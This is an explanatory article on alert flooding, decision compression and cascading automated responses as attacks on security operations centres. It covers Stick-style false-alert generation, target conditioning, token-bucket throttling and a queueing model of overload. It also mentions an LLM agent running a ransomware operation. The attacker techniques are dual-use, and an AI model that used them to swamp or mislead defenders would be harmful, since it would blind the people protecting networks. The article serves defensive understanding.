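# Alert flooding, compressed decision time and cascading responses as attacks on automated cyber defences

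## How automated cyber defences turn events into actions

An automated cyber defence is a set of programs that record activity on an organisation's computers and networks, pick out what looks like an attack, and sometimes act on it before a person has looked. The action may be small, such as locking one account for half an hour, or large, such as cutting a server off from the network. An alert is a message from a detection system that some activity matches a rule or looks abnormal. Large organisations usually run their automated defences through a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that receive alerts and decide what to do about them.

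An attacker can also use this automation against its owner. Someone who knows roughly how events become alerts, and alerts become actions, can trigger more alerts than the defence can process, leave it less time for each one, or cause it to block the people it protects. One such action can then set off others. The easiest way to see why these attacks work is to follow an ordinary event through the whole chain.

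### From a failed login to a locked account

Suppose a login server receives forty wrong passwords for one employee's account within five minutes. An attacker may be guessing, or the employee's old phone may still be trying last month's password each time it checks for mail. The server writes each failure to a log. At this stage, there are only forty lines of telemetry, the general name for the logs, metrics and traces that a system records about itself.

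Several kinds of tool read telemetry. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with known attack patterns. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and can disconnect the machine from the network. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from other tools and systems in one place and applies rules across them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of large SIEM installations that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and check them against hundreds or thousands of rules.

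The forty failures can trigger an alert in two ways. A rule may contain a threshold (a count, rate or score above which a system raises an alert or acts), such as more than twenty failures on one account in five minutes. Or a statistical model may compare the activity with the account's usual behaviour and give it an anomaly score, so that forty failures at three in the morning from an unfamiliar country score higher than forty at nine on a Monday. Someone also has to choose the threshold for the anomaly score.

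The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, when an analyst closes it, investigates it, or refers it to someone else. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and search for threats. A Tier 1 analyst looking at the forty failures would want to know whether the forty-first attempt succeeded, where the attempts came from, and whether the employee had recently changed the password. The answers may well be in different tools. A survey that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Omdia found that SOC teams work across 10.9 consoles on average, according to Microsoft's summary in *Unify now or pay later* (2026).

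The last step is the response. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of actions that start when a given alert arrives. A playbook for failed logins might look up the source address, open a ticket, lock the account and block the address. Somebody has to design every playbook in advance, a weakness noted in a vendor's analysis published by The Hacker News (2026). This has led to interest in agents, which are language models that can use tools and choose their own next step. *CAI Fluency* (2025) distinguishes automation, which carries out predefined tasks, from autonomy, which requires adapting to circumstances. The playbook always looks up the address first, but an agent might instead query the mail server, find that an old phone is causing the failed logins, and close the alert.

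The security vendor Rapid7 lists repeated failed logins among the alerts best suited to AI-assisted classification because, it says, they take up analysts' time and add little. It is less clear how far such tools have been adopted. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's page on a survey by the training institute SANS, reports that 79% of security operations centres (SOCs) use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

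### How much the machine may do alone

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) sorts security operations centres into five levels of autonomy. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1, software ranks alerts or recommends what to check. At Level 2, it prepares a response, such as locking an account, and waits for an analyst to approve it. At Level 3, an agent carries out defined tasks and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. At Level 4, agents run most of the centre with minimal human involvement. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a six-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars, with scripted tools near the bottom. Its Level 5, full autonomy, remains an aspiration.

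People more often describe human oversight with three terms. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a human as "in the loop" if the system cannot complete any task without human confirmation, and "on the loop" if the system normally acts alone but people can override it. If they cannot override it even afterwards, the human is "out of the loop". People use these terms loosely, though. The five-level framework uses "human-in-the-loop" for its Level 3, where most actions need no human approval.

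Every arrangement has a default action, which is what the system does when no person or further check intervenes in time. If locking an account requires an analyst's approval, the account stays open when the analyst doesn't respond, but if the analyst can only veto the lock, the system locks the account. An attacker who keeps the analyst too busy to respond in time therefore gets whichever outcome the designers chose as the default.

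### Why defenders automate

False alerts are common partly because intrusions are rare. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, showed more than two decades ago that when intrusions are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. For example, if ten of a million daily events are malicious, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events raises about 1,010 alerts a day, 99% of them false.

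*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports a measurement by Yang and colleagues in a working SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, or about two to thirteen alerts a day. Another 27% were attempts that had not led to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. "False positive" is therefore a slightly misleading label for much of this harmless activity, because the rules correctly detected what they were written to detect.

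There is no agreed figure for how many alerts a typical organisation receives each day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in SOCs, puts the median at roughly 100 and the largest environments near 1,000, but acknowledges reports of well over ten thousand. Much of the disagreement probably comes from counting alerts at different stages of processing. In the SOC that *SherAgent* (2026) studied, thousands of raw alerts arrived daily, and hundreds still needed human attention after filtering and deduplication. Analysts there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours a day, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of more than nine analysts.

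Unsurprisingly, a lot of alerts get no attention at all. The figures that circulate most widely on this point come from companies that sell the remedy:

- Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 practitioners and managers. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives the results: 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier, with 63% unaddressed.
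- The Omdia survey for Microsoft, of 300 security professionals in mid-2025, put the uninvestigated share at 42% and false positives at an estimated 46%.
- The vendor's analysis in The Hacker News has about 60% of alerts going unreviewed, whether an organisation handles them in-house or pays someone else to.

The surveys used different samples and questions, which would explain why their figures range from 42% to 63%, and they relied on what respondents said about their own workplaces. The exact share is therefore unreliable, but the finding that it is large is more believable because it follows from volumes and handling times like those in *SherAgent*.

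The other reason for automating is speed. Breakout time is the interval between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), drawing on its own cases, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. An analyst who picks up an alert the instant it arrives and takes the usual 10 to 20 minutes over it has used between a third and two-thirds of that average.

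In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself, so the drop reflects a change in how these groups do business as much as faster attacks. The pattern also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In the same year, the median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, and quick reactions don't help against an intrusion that raises no alert.

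Kutscher concludes from the hand-off figure that defenders should treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second intrusion. This is sensible advice against the criminals Mandiant meets, but it also means that alerts that are easier to trigger get urgent treatment.

### The dispute over "machine speed"

Joe Slowik, who works for the alerting vendor Dataminr, told a London conference in June 2026 that human-only defence is "doomed to fail", Infosecurity Magazine reported. His example was React2Shell, a software flaw that attackers exploited within hours, while a purely human SOC might have needed days to write its report. Slowik would still have people make the decisions, with AI gathering and summarising the evidence.

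In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, the practitioners Badlani and Bansal (2026) argue that the alert often fires on time, but the response then waits for someone to authorise it. They point to JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig described in July 2026, in which a language-model agent ran the whole attack. When one of its login attempts failed, the agent had a working alternative 31 seconds later. Badlani and Bansal would let machines take easily reversed steps and keep people in charge of drastic ones, such as isolating a production server.

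The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece from May 2026, argues that AI can shrink the time spent gathering and interpreting evidence almost to nothing, but that a person who must approve the action still limits the decision cycle to human speed. In its view, review adds delay and no safety if that person cannot check the machine's reasoning in the time available. This is a good argument against sham review but a weaker one for removing review, because the piece also concedes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to trust most of these systems to act alone.

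In the September 2026 MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the premise that fast automated attacks are new. Hutchins points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and that the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003. Breakout times were also falling before generative AI reached the market. According to Hutchins, vendors use "machine speed" to mean that AI might take over the few stages of a ransomware attack that people still carry out by hand.

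The essay's best point is that the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, not only triage. If the remedy takes 30 minutes, an attacker of average speed wins even against a SOC that triages in milliseconds. Hutchins would rather spend the money on prevention: keeping stored credentials where an intruder cannot read them, giving every machine a different administrator password, and stopping office computers from talking directly to one another.

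Hutchins's claim that attacks automated by AI are extremely rare will go out of date sooner than the rest of this case. JadePuffer is at least one counterexample, though Kutscher also declined to name AI as the direct cause of the 2025 breaches. The point about the 29 minutes holds whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

Hutchins does, however, support automatic response in some cases. The same essay recommends that certain alerts, such as those for the theft of stored credentials, immediately quarantine the machine and lock the user's credentials, without AI or prior triage. Its reasons are that ordinary users almost never set off such alerts by accident, and that reconnecting a laptop is easier than undoing a ransomware attack. Both claims are plausible, but a low rate of accidents doesn't rule out someone setting off the alert on purpose.

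The two camps disagree about language models and budgets, but both end up with more actions that no person approves beforehand. Talk of speed may itself encourage this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that whole cyber operations run much more slowly than their fastest technical steps because people and bureaucracies have to decide what they want. It suggests that fear of a rival delegating decisions to AI may do more to spread the practice than real advances in capability.

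### Decision compression

In cyber defence, decision compression is a reduction in the time available for each decision, so that a person or program decides on less evidence or a default rule determines the outcome. It differs from Badlani and Bansal's decision latency, which is the time a defender takes to decide.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Untying the Ooda Loop* traces American military thinking about speed to John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. It warns that automation is now merging the first two steps and removing the loop's ability to correct itself. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, also writes that decision timelines compress as AI enters the loop.

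By March 2026 the phrase was appearing in press coverage of AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war. The defence-technology outlet iHLS explains it as a much shorter window for review in which commanders technically remain in the loop. Vision of Humanity reports a target of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Fortune (2026) quoted Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, describing the machine's recommendations as in some ways quicker than "the speed of thought". But in RUSI's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than 'speed of thought'* (2026), the analyst Prerana Joshi called faster synthesis of data helpful to decision-makers. The NHI Mgmt Group's industry glossary uses a related security term, "decision-trust compression", in warning that compressed workflows can fail silently.

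An army that speeds up its own targeting has chosen to do so and can, in principle, slow down, whereas in a cyber attack the opponent shortens the defender's decision time. The closer military parallel is nuclear launch on warning, where decision time depends on the missiles in flight and, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes, may shrink to minutes.

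### The attacker's three levers

An outsider can influence the chain at several points, most obviously through the number of alerts. Anyone who can reach a login page can generate failed logins, which a good defence can't ignore. An attacker can produce forty of them with almost no effort, while an analyst may need fifteen minutes to examine them.

An attacker can also shorten the time available for each decision by moving faster once inside a network, or by acting when few analysts are on duty. Raising the number of alerts also reduces this time, because a SOC with a fixed staff must either spend less time on each alert or leave more of them unopened.

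The last thing an attacker can exploit is the set of rules that trigger action. If twenty failed logins lock an account, someone who can't guess the password can still keep the owner out. The attacker doesn't need to break in, only to generate enough activity to cross a preset threshold. Time pressure adds to the problem because the less time analysts have, the more cases get the default action, and an attacker who knows the default can plan around it.

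## Flooding the defence with false alerts

Anyone who knows which patterns a detector responds to can reproduce them in harmless traffic and raise an alert. A feint is activity meant to raise an alert rather than to achieve an intrusion. An alert flood, which some researchers call an alert storm, occurs when someone deliberately causes more alerts than the defence can examine.

Anyone can guess that repeated failed logins will raise an alert. An attacker can look up what triggers many other kinds of alert, because the detection rules are public.

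### From public rules to false attacks

Snort is a free intrusion detection system that compares each packet (a small unit of data sent over a network) with a list of signatures, or descriptions of known attacks. A signature may specify a port number and a sequence of bytes, so anyone who reads it can work out what kind of packet would trigger an alert.

In March 2001 word spread of a tool called Stick, which exploited this. *Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, Giovanni, explains the design. Snort's rules have a regular grammar, like a programming language, so Giovanni wrote a compiler that turned a file of rules into a program that generated matching packets. Stick built its false attacks from whatever rules the detector was using and gave the packets random source addresses, which made them harder to filter out than a fixed set of false attacks would have been.

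Stick also exploited the way many detectors of the period handled TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Two computers using TCP exchange a three-message handshake before sending any data. To save time, these detectors examined each packet on its own, so a packet that looked like an attack raised an alert even if no handshake had taken place. The attacker therefore needed only one packet per alert and no reply. Giovanni reports more than 450 alarms within two seconds.

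Others had the same idea at about the same time. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) describe Stick and a similar tool, Snot, as translating Snort signatures directly into synthetic attack traffic, and used a similar technique to test detectors. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a tool that could imitate almost all of the several hundred signatures in Snort's rule files, but decided not to release it. They named the attack "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo.

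Snort's developers responded in version 1.8 by adding a module that tracks TCP conversations and ignores packets that don't belong to one. According to *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013), this forces an outside attacker to send at least three packets per alert and to find a computer on the monitored network that will answer. The module makes flooding harder only where there is a handshake to check, and some protocols have none. Some real attacks also fit into a single packet, so their signatures have to ignore the state of the conversation.

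Ping, the message one computer sends to check whether another is reachable, has no handshake. In *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025), a simple flood of pings against four Snort sensors produced more than 103,000 alerts. The detection rule kept generating alerts until the flood stopped, and the testers concluded that it needed tuning. A better rule would have prevented most of these alerts, but a team may not discover that a rule is badly tuned until a flood triggers it.

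Attackers can trigger false alerts even in detectors based on machine learning, which have no rule file to read. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, tested four published detectors on MQTT, a lightweight protocol that industrial sensors use to report their readings. Their attacker already controls one sensor and sends valid, harmless messages with specially chosen content, which the server accepts. The detectors classified between 80.19% and 100% of 83,016 such messages as attacks, three of them usually with very high confidence.

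The training data probably explains much of this. About a fifth of the harmless packets in the dataset were MQTT, and none of the attack packets were, so the detectors had seen only ordinary MQTT traffic. Ahsan and Liu found that their altered messages were about five times as far from ordinary MQTT messages as the real attacks were. Retraining the detectors on the altered messages fixed the false alarms but sharply reduced performance on several classes of real attack. The experiment used unencrypted traffic and detectors all trained on the same dataset, so the success rates may not carry over to commercial products. Still, the attacker caused false alerts without access to the detectors' design or training data.

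### Lost alerts, hidden alerts and full disks

A flood can do several kinds of damage, which call for different remedies. One is that the sensor may fail. Coretez G., who wrote the tool Stick, reported in the mailing-list message *Stick DOS* that Snort on a Linux machine reached 100% processor use and began dropping packets, and that a commercial product, RealSecure, failed two seconds after the attack began. These were the tool author's own tests on 2001 hardware. The mechanism still matters because a sensor never examines the packets it drops. If one of them belongs to a real attack, there is no alert for an analyst to find later.

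Storage can also run out. Tedesco and Aickelin replayed a recorded flood of 587,482 packets, which had taken 80 seconds to send, through a detector called Firestorm. Firestorm produced 300,299 alerts and about 472 megabytes of logs. A flood at that rate would write roughly 510 gigabytes in a day. Modern disks can hold that, but a SOC whose SIEM supplier charges by volume would face a noticeably higher bill.

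In other cases every alert arrives, but the one that matters is too hard to find. This was Giovanni's main aim with Stick, which the paper describes as an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". The paper points out that organisations hire just enough people for a normal load, and gives the example of one real attack in a list of 60,000 alerts. At ten minutes per alert, the lower end of what analysts took in the SOC that *SherAgent* studied, checking the list would take 10,000 hours. Even at one second per alert, it would take nearly 17 hours.

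More hardware can fix a failing sensor or a full disk, but it only delivers the 60,000 alerts to the analysts more reliably.

Small amounts of noise can hide an attack too, if the noise changes how the detector labels the attack. In Giovanni's example, an attacker searches a network for machines infected with a particular Trojan by probing the same port on many machines, which is a recognisable pattern. If the attacker also probes random other ports, the detector may report a general port scan instead. The response team then treats the search as a routine scan and may never look at the packets that would reveal its purpose.

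Ahsan and Liu tried to measure the delay that a modest number of false alerts would cause. They simulated a team that could investigate 120 alerts an hour and was already receiving 115 to 119. Up to 16% of the alerts were false. Over a simulated day, the waiting time of genuine alerts, which the paper describes as a total for all of them, rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours. The paper presents this as a delay of up to two hours, but there would be more than 2,000 genuine alerts in a day, so each would wait about three seconds longer on average.

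This result is much weaker than it sounds, partly because the simulation kept the total number of alerts below what the team could handle. An attacker has no reason to stay under that limit. Once alerts arrive faster than analysts can deal with them, the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts, and the analysts have to choose which alerts to skip.

### False alerts that accuse, discredit or train

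Patton and colleagues list several uses for false alerts that don't depend on volume. An attacker can forge the source of an apparent attack to make one organisation seem to be attacking another. Enough planted alerts may also discredit a detector's logs as evidence, since nobody can show which entries are genuine.

Something like the forged accusation happened in 2024 to the owner of a server that ran a relay for the anonymity network Tor, among other things. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) reports that the owner received a complaint that the server was probing other machines. The server's services showed no signs of compromise, and a recording of its traffic captured no outgoing probes. The probes were real, but someone was sending them from elsewhere with the relay's address forged as the source.

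Patton and colleagues also describe "target conditioning", which works more slowly. The attacker repeatedly triggers an alert with harmless activity until the administrator investigates it and marks it as a false positive. The attacker then uses the same activity for a real intrusion. An attacker can similarly feed a detector that learns from past traffic odd but harmless behaviour until it classifies that behaviour as normal.

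Conditioning would work best if defenders rarely reconsidered what they had decided to ignore, and there is now good evidence that they rarely do. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examines nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules written in Sigma, a format that can be translated for many SIEM products. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in specified circumstances. Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

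It made no measurable difference whether the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique. The paper suggests this is because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing, which removes the alert that would have led someone to reconsider the exclusion.

Many exclusions are also easy to satisfy. Of those that depend on a file's name or location, 64.1% would apply to any program with the right filename, even one without special privileges. The rules are public, so an attacker can read the exclusions.

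The paper's examples are ordinary, such as security software that deleted and re-created its own scheduled tasks during upgrades. None of this is evidence that attackers cause exclusions on purpose. Organisations may also manage their private rules more carefully than the maintainers of a public collection do, though a full alert queue gives them the same reason to add exceptions and little time to review them.

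### Throttling and compressing the flood

The obvious technical answer to a flood is to limit how many alerts the detector passes on. Tedesco and Aickelin did this with a token bucket, a standard method for controlling the flow of data. (Their paper carries the date 2013, but its references stop in 2003 and its test machine was a 667 MHz PowerBook.)

The bucket holds tokens up to a fixed capacity, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. A full bucket discards new tokens, so a quiet week doesn't build up an unlimited supply of them. Each alert must take a token to get through. If the bucket is empty, the detector drops the alert or handles it some other way.

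Suppose the capacity is 10 tokens and one new token arrives each second. If eight alerts arrive together after a quiet spell, all eight get through. If a flood of 500 alerts a second then lasts for a minute, the first few alerts use up the remaining tokens, and after that only one alert a second passes. Of 30,000 alerts, the analyst sees about 60. Doubling the rate of the flood would barely change that number.

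Tedesco and Aickelin applied these same settings to the recorded flood and cut it from 300,299 alerts to 109. This is roughly the number expected, since ten saved tokens plus one more for each of 80 seconds would allow about 90 alerts of the type that made up the flood, and the bucket did not limit other types. The log shrank from 472,192 kilobytes to 172. They report that the running time fell by 60%, but their measurements of 81.3 seconds before and 50.3 after give a reduction of 38%.

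Dropping alerts loses evidence, so they also considered compression. Run-length encoding replaces a series of identical alerts with one copy and a count, as in the system log line "last message repeated 500 times". This alone loses the time of each repetition, but the detector can preserve it by storing only the gap since the previous alert, which takes two bytes.

| Method | Log size (kilobytes) | Compression |
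|---|---:|---:|
| None | 472,193 | 1 to 1 |
| gzip, a general-purpose compression program | 5,380 | 88 to 1 |
| Run-length encoding with time gaps | 755 | 626 to 1 |
| Run-length encoding alone | 172 | 2,752 to 1 |

Tedesco and Aickelin measured the gzip result by running the program, but calculated the two run-length figures from the earlier experiment, assuming that every alert in the flood is the same. Stick was already randomising its source addresses in 2001, and random values hardly compress. A defender has to store those addresses in full or discard them. The 626 to 1 ratio is therefore best read as what compression can achieve against the simplest kind of flood.

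### How a throttle can hide an attack

A token bucket does not distinguish real alerts from false ones. In the example above, once the flood has emptied the bucket, a real alert gets through only if it arrives just after a new token. With 500 false alerts arriving each second, the chance of that is about one in 500. Without the throttle, the real alert would at least have been logged.

Compressing repeated alerts into a single entry with a count shortens the list, but it can also hide a real alert. If the real alert has the same signature as the false ones, the detector may just add one to the count. The analyst then sees that an alert recurred 30,000 times and has no reason to think that one of them was different.

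Giving each signature its own bucket stops a flood of pings from using up the tokens for, say, database attacks. An attacker can get round this by flooding the same signature that the real attack will trigger, or by spreading the flood across many signatures. Stick's 450 alarms in two seconds, divided among several hundred signatures, come to less than one per signature per second. If each bucket gained one token a second, none would run out, and the whole flood would reach the analyst.

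Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, accept that plain throttling can help an attacker conceal an intrusion. They use an attack graph to decide which alerts to keep. An attack graph is a map of the steps by which someone could move through a particular network. Suppose a company has a web server that faces the internet and a database behind it. One step on the graph is breaking into the web server. The consequence of that step is control of the server, which is the condition for the next step, attacking the database from the server. Software can build the graph from vulnerability scans.

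When an alert arrives, the system finds the matching step and looks for earlier alerts about steps that could have led to it. It then links an alert about the database to last night's alert about the web server. Some older systems searched only a limited window of recent alerts, so an attacker could break the link by triggering a flood of alerts between the two steps. The method that Tedesco and Aickelin adapted avoids this by keeping the latest alert for every step, however long ago it arrived.

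Each step then gets its own token bucket, so a flood aimed at one step cannot use up another's tokens. Even if a flood swamps a step completely, the system still records that the step took place. Alerts that match nothing on the graph get one bucket per signature. With 2 tokens a second and a capacity of 20, the system reduced a flood of 300,741 alerts to 696.

That is a good result on volume, but the experiment couldn't test the more important claim, that the graph preserves the alerts that matter. In a companion paper on the same experiment, *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008), Tedesco and Aickelin acknowledge that the recorded traffic contained no multi-step attack. They added a step to the graph for each machine under attack and gave it plausible consequences. They also say it is unrealistic to assume that all alerts at one step are identical, though they consider the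 loss acceptable.

The method also depends on the graph. An attack on a vulnerability that no scan has found isn't on the graph, so its alerts fall back to the per-signature buckets, with all the weaknesses described above. Someone also has to update the graph whenever the network changes. The method is still a clear improvement on a plain throttle, because the attacker has to flood the right steps on a graph that outsiders can't normally see.

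### Have attackers really done this?

Patton and colleagues wrote in 2001 that it was difficult to say whether anyone was already exploiting false alerts. It is still difficult, because a victim can see that a flood and an intrusion coincided but seldom has evidence of why the flood took place. Most of the better-known cases also involve floods of traffic, email or login requests rather than intrusion alerts, though these keep people busy in much the same way.

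Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic, have the longest record as a suspected distraction. In September 2012 the FBI and two partner organisations warned American banks about criminals who were stealing staff credentials and making fraudulent wire transfers. Some banks had suffered denial-of-service attacks before and after the transfers. The FBI and its partners judged that these attacks were probably meant to keep staff from noticing the transfers in time to stop them. This inference is based on timing, but it is fairly strong because a bank has only a short time to recall a transfer.

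The Sony case is weaker evidence. In 2011 intruders stole data on about 77 million accounts from its PlayStation Network while the company was defending itself against denial-of-service attacks. Sony told the US Congress that these attacks might have made the intrusion harder to detect, perhaps by design. It also said it might never know whether the attackers were working with the intruders or had unwittingly given them cover. Sony had an interest in suggesting that the two groups worked together, because that would help excuse its failure to detect the theft.

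The intent is much clearer when criminals flood someone's inbox before impersonating the help desk. In a campaign Microsoft described in May 2024, criminals signed an employee's address up to large numbers of mailing lists. They then phoned, posing as technical support, and offered to fix the spam, hoping to persuade the employee to grant remote access. That offer connects the flood to the intrusion, so nobody has to infer a link from timing. But the flood's main purpose was to give the caller a reason to ring, and any distraction of the security team was a secondary benefit.

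Repeated login prompts also have a well-documented purpose, which is to give an attacker more chances to get a tired or confused person to approve one, and not really to distract. In 2022 someone who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval, and Uber's account says that the contractor eventually accepted one.

Another theory is that attackers send bulk phishing emails to hide a single targeted one, which reaches its recipient while the mail team works through thousands of crude messages. This is plausible, and bulk email is cheap to send, but it is hard to find a public case in which investigators established such a plan. The two mailings need not have anything in common, and bulk phishing is so frequent that a targeted message will often arrive during a wave of it by chance.

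There is solid evidence that criminals use floods to pressure people, and reasonable but indirect evidence that they use them to distract people. There is little public evidence of the attack that Stick was built to demonstrate, in which a flood of false intrusion alerts conceals a real one. This may be partly because victims who never find the real alert have nothing to report. Attackers may also rarely need the trick, since so many genuine alerts already go unread.

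### The October 2026 surge

In October 2026 defenders faced something very like an alert flood, though there is no sign that anyone planned it. On 21 October the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities known together as PHP2Shell. Details had leaked beforehand, and many people were already scanning for vulnerable servers when the fixes came out.

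Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by a company that filters web traffic, counted about 250,000 requests from tools named after the bug in roughly a day and a half. About a third were labelled as defensive checks. The label alone doesn't prove that they were, but Fastly found that these requests behaved like small, harmless probes. Much of the noise therefore seems to have come from people checking whether they or their customers were safe.

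Defenders then added false alerts of their own. Two signatures that circulated for detecting PHP2Shell mostly matched attacks on React2Shell, the older flaw in different software. In the hour that Fastly measured, React2Shell accounted for 98.6% of the matches for one signature and 99.9% for the other. The attacks were real, but to anyone who installed these signatures, they would have looked like an enormous PHP2Shell campaign.

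Supposed exploits also spread quickly. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at the security company Armadin, says her team spent days sorting through hundreds of them to determine which posed a real threat. Many didn't work. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said most public exploits for PHP2Shell didn't work either, and that many were "vibe coded", meaning written by AI. Experts still had to spend time finding out whether an exploit worked, even though plausible ones had become much easier to write.

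Experienced teams made mistakes under this pressure. Sophos reported a successful break-in at a customer, then withdrew the report on 22 October after closer analysis found only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October and retracted the statement two days later, as SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports. Both companies corrected themselves promptly and in public, but a smaller team might not have had time to recheck its findings.

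The shortage of responders affected real victims too. Reuters surveyed 16 companies for an article published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The chief executive of one of them, Sygnia, said that on 29 October it had turned away as many hacked companies as it had from January to June. Most of the firms reported large increases in incidents, often between 30% and 100%, but Sophos and Huntress had no more than a year earlier. At Rapid7, total incidents rose by 41% while the number of severe cases stayed level.

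PHP2Shell was only one part of that month's workload, and probably a small part of the damage. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks and a handful of confirmed break-ins. One reason for so few break-ins is that an exploit built for one server rarely works on another without adjustment.

The few attacks that succeeded were serious, though. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a campaign, reported by Dream Research, that took full control of 24 Palo Alto firewalls in four countries, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, which many owners probably didn't know. A team that spent that week checking its websites could have worked through every alert it received without checking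 the firewall.

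## How overload shortens each decision

Suppose a security team can clear 60 alerts an hour and normally receives 50. An attacker then adds 100 false alerts an hour for three hours. While the flood lasts, 150 alerts arrive each hour and the team clears 60, so the backlog grows by 90 an hour and reaches 270. When the flood stops, the backlog shrinks by only 10 alerts an hour, so the team needs another 27 hours to clear it.

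If the team handles alerts in order of arrival, a genuine alert that arrives as the flood ends waits four and a half hours before anyone opens it. That is more than nine times CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. A long wait may also exceed a timeout, in which case the system takes the default action.

Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. A team that normally receives 58 alerts an hour would end the same flood with only a slightly larger backlog, 294 alerts, but would need 147 hours, or about six days, to clear it. These alert rates are not high, since *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a figure of more than 17,000 alerts a week for a typical enterprise SOC, or about 100 an hour.

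The team can avoid the queue by rushing its decisions or by ignoring some alerts. Fifteen analysts who spend 15 minutes on each alert clear 60 an hour. If 150 arrive each hour, the analysts could cut their time to six minutes per alert, which is decision compression, or keep to 15 minutes and leave 90 unopened. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out which does less harm.

### When each new alert interrupts the last

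Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, call an alert flood an informational denial-of-service attack because it uses up an operator's attention instead of a server's capacity. Their example is a nuclear power plant's control room, where warnings appear across a screen full of meters. The operator can inspect only one alert at a time and turns to each new one as soon as it appears.

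In the simplest version of the model, alerts arrive at random at an average rate β. An operator needs an uninterrupted time τ to judge an alert, and then judges it correctly with probability p. An inspection shorter than τ achieves nothing.

Huang and Zhu's remedy is to highlight only every m-th alert and make the others easy to overlook, for example by showing them in a pale colour without a sound. Throttling would remove those alerts before they reached the screen. Here the operator has until the next highlighted alert, which is m alerts later. The inspection therefore gets enough time if no more than m − 1 new alerts arrive within τ. The chance that it ends in a correct judgement is:

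p × Σ e^(−βτ) (βτ)^n / n!, summed over n from 0 to m − 1

Each term after the summation sign is the probability that exactly n alerts arrive in that time. Suppose that one alert arrives each minute on average and a judgement takes two minutes, so βτ = 2, and that p = 1. An operator who turns to every alert (m = 1) succeeds only if two minutes pass without a new one, which happens 13.5% of the time. If the operator inspects only every third alert (m = 3), up to two new alerts can arrive without interrupting the judgement, and the chance of success rises to 67.7%.

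| Alerts inspected | Chance that an inspection is correct | Share of all alerts judged correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every one (m = 1) | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Every second (m = 2) | 40.6% | 20.3% |
| Every third (m = 3) | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| Every fourth (m = 4) | 85.7% | 21.4% |
| Every fifth (m = 5) | 94.7% | 18.9% |

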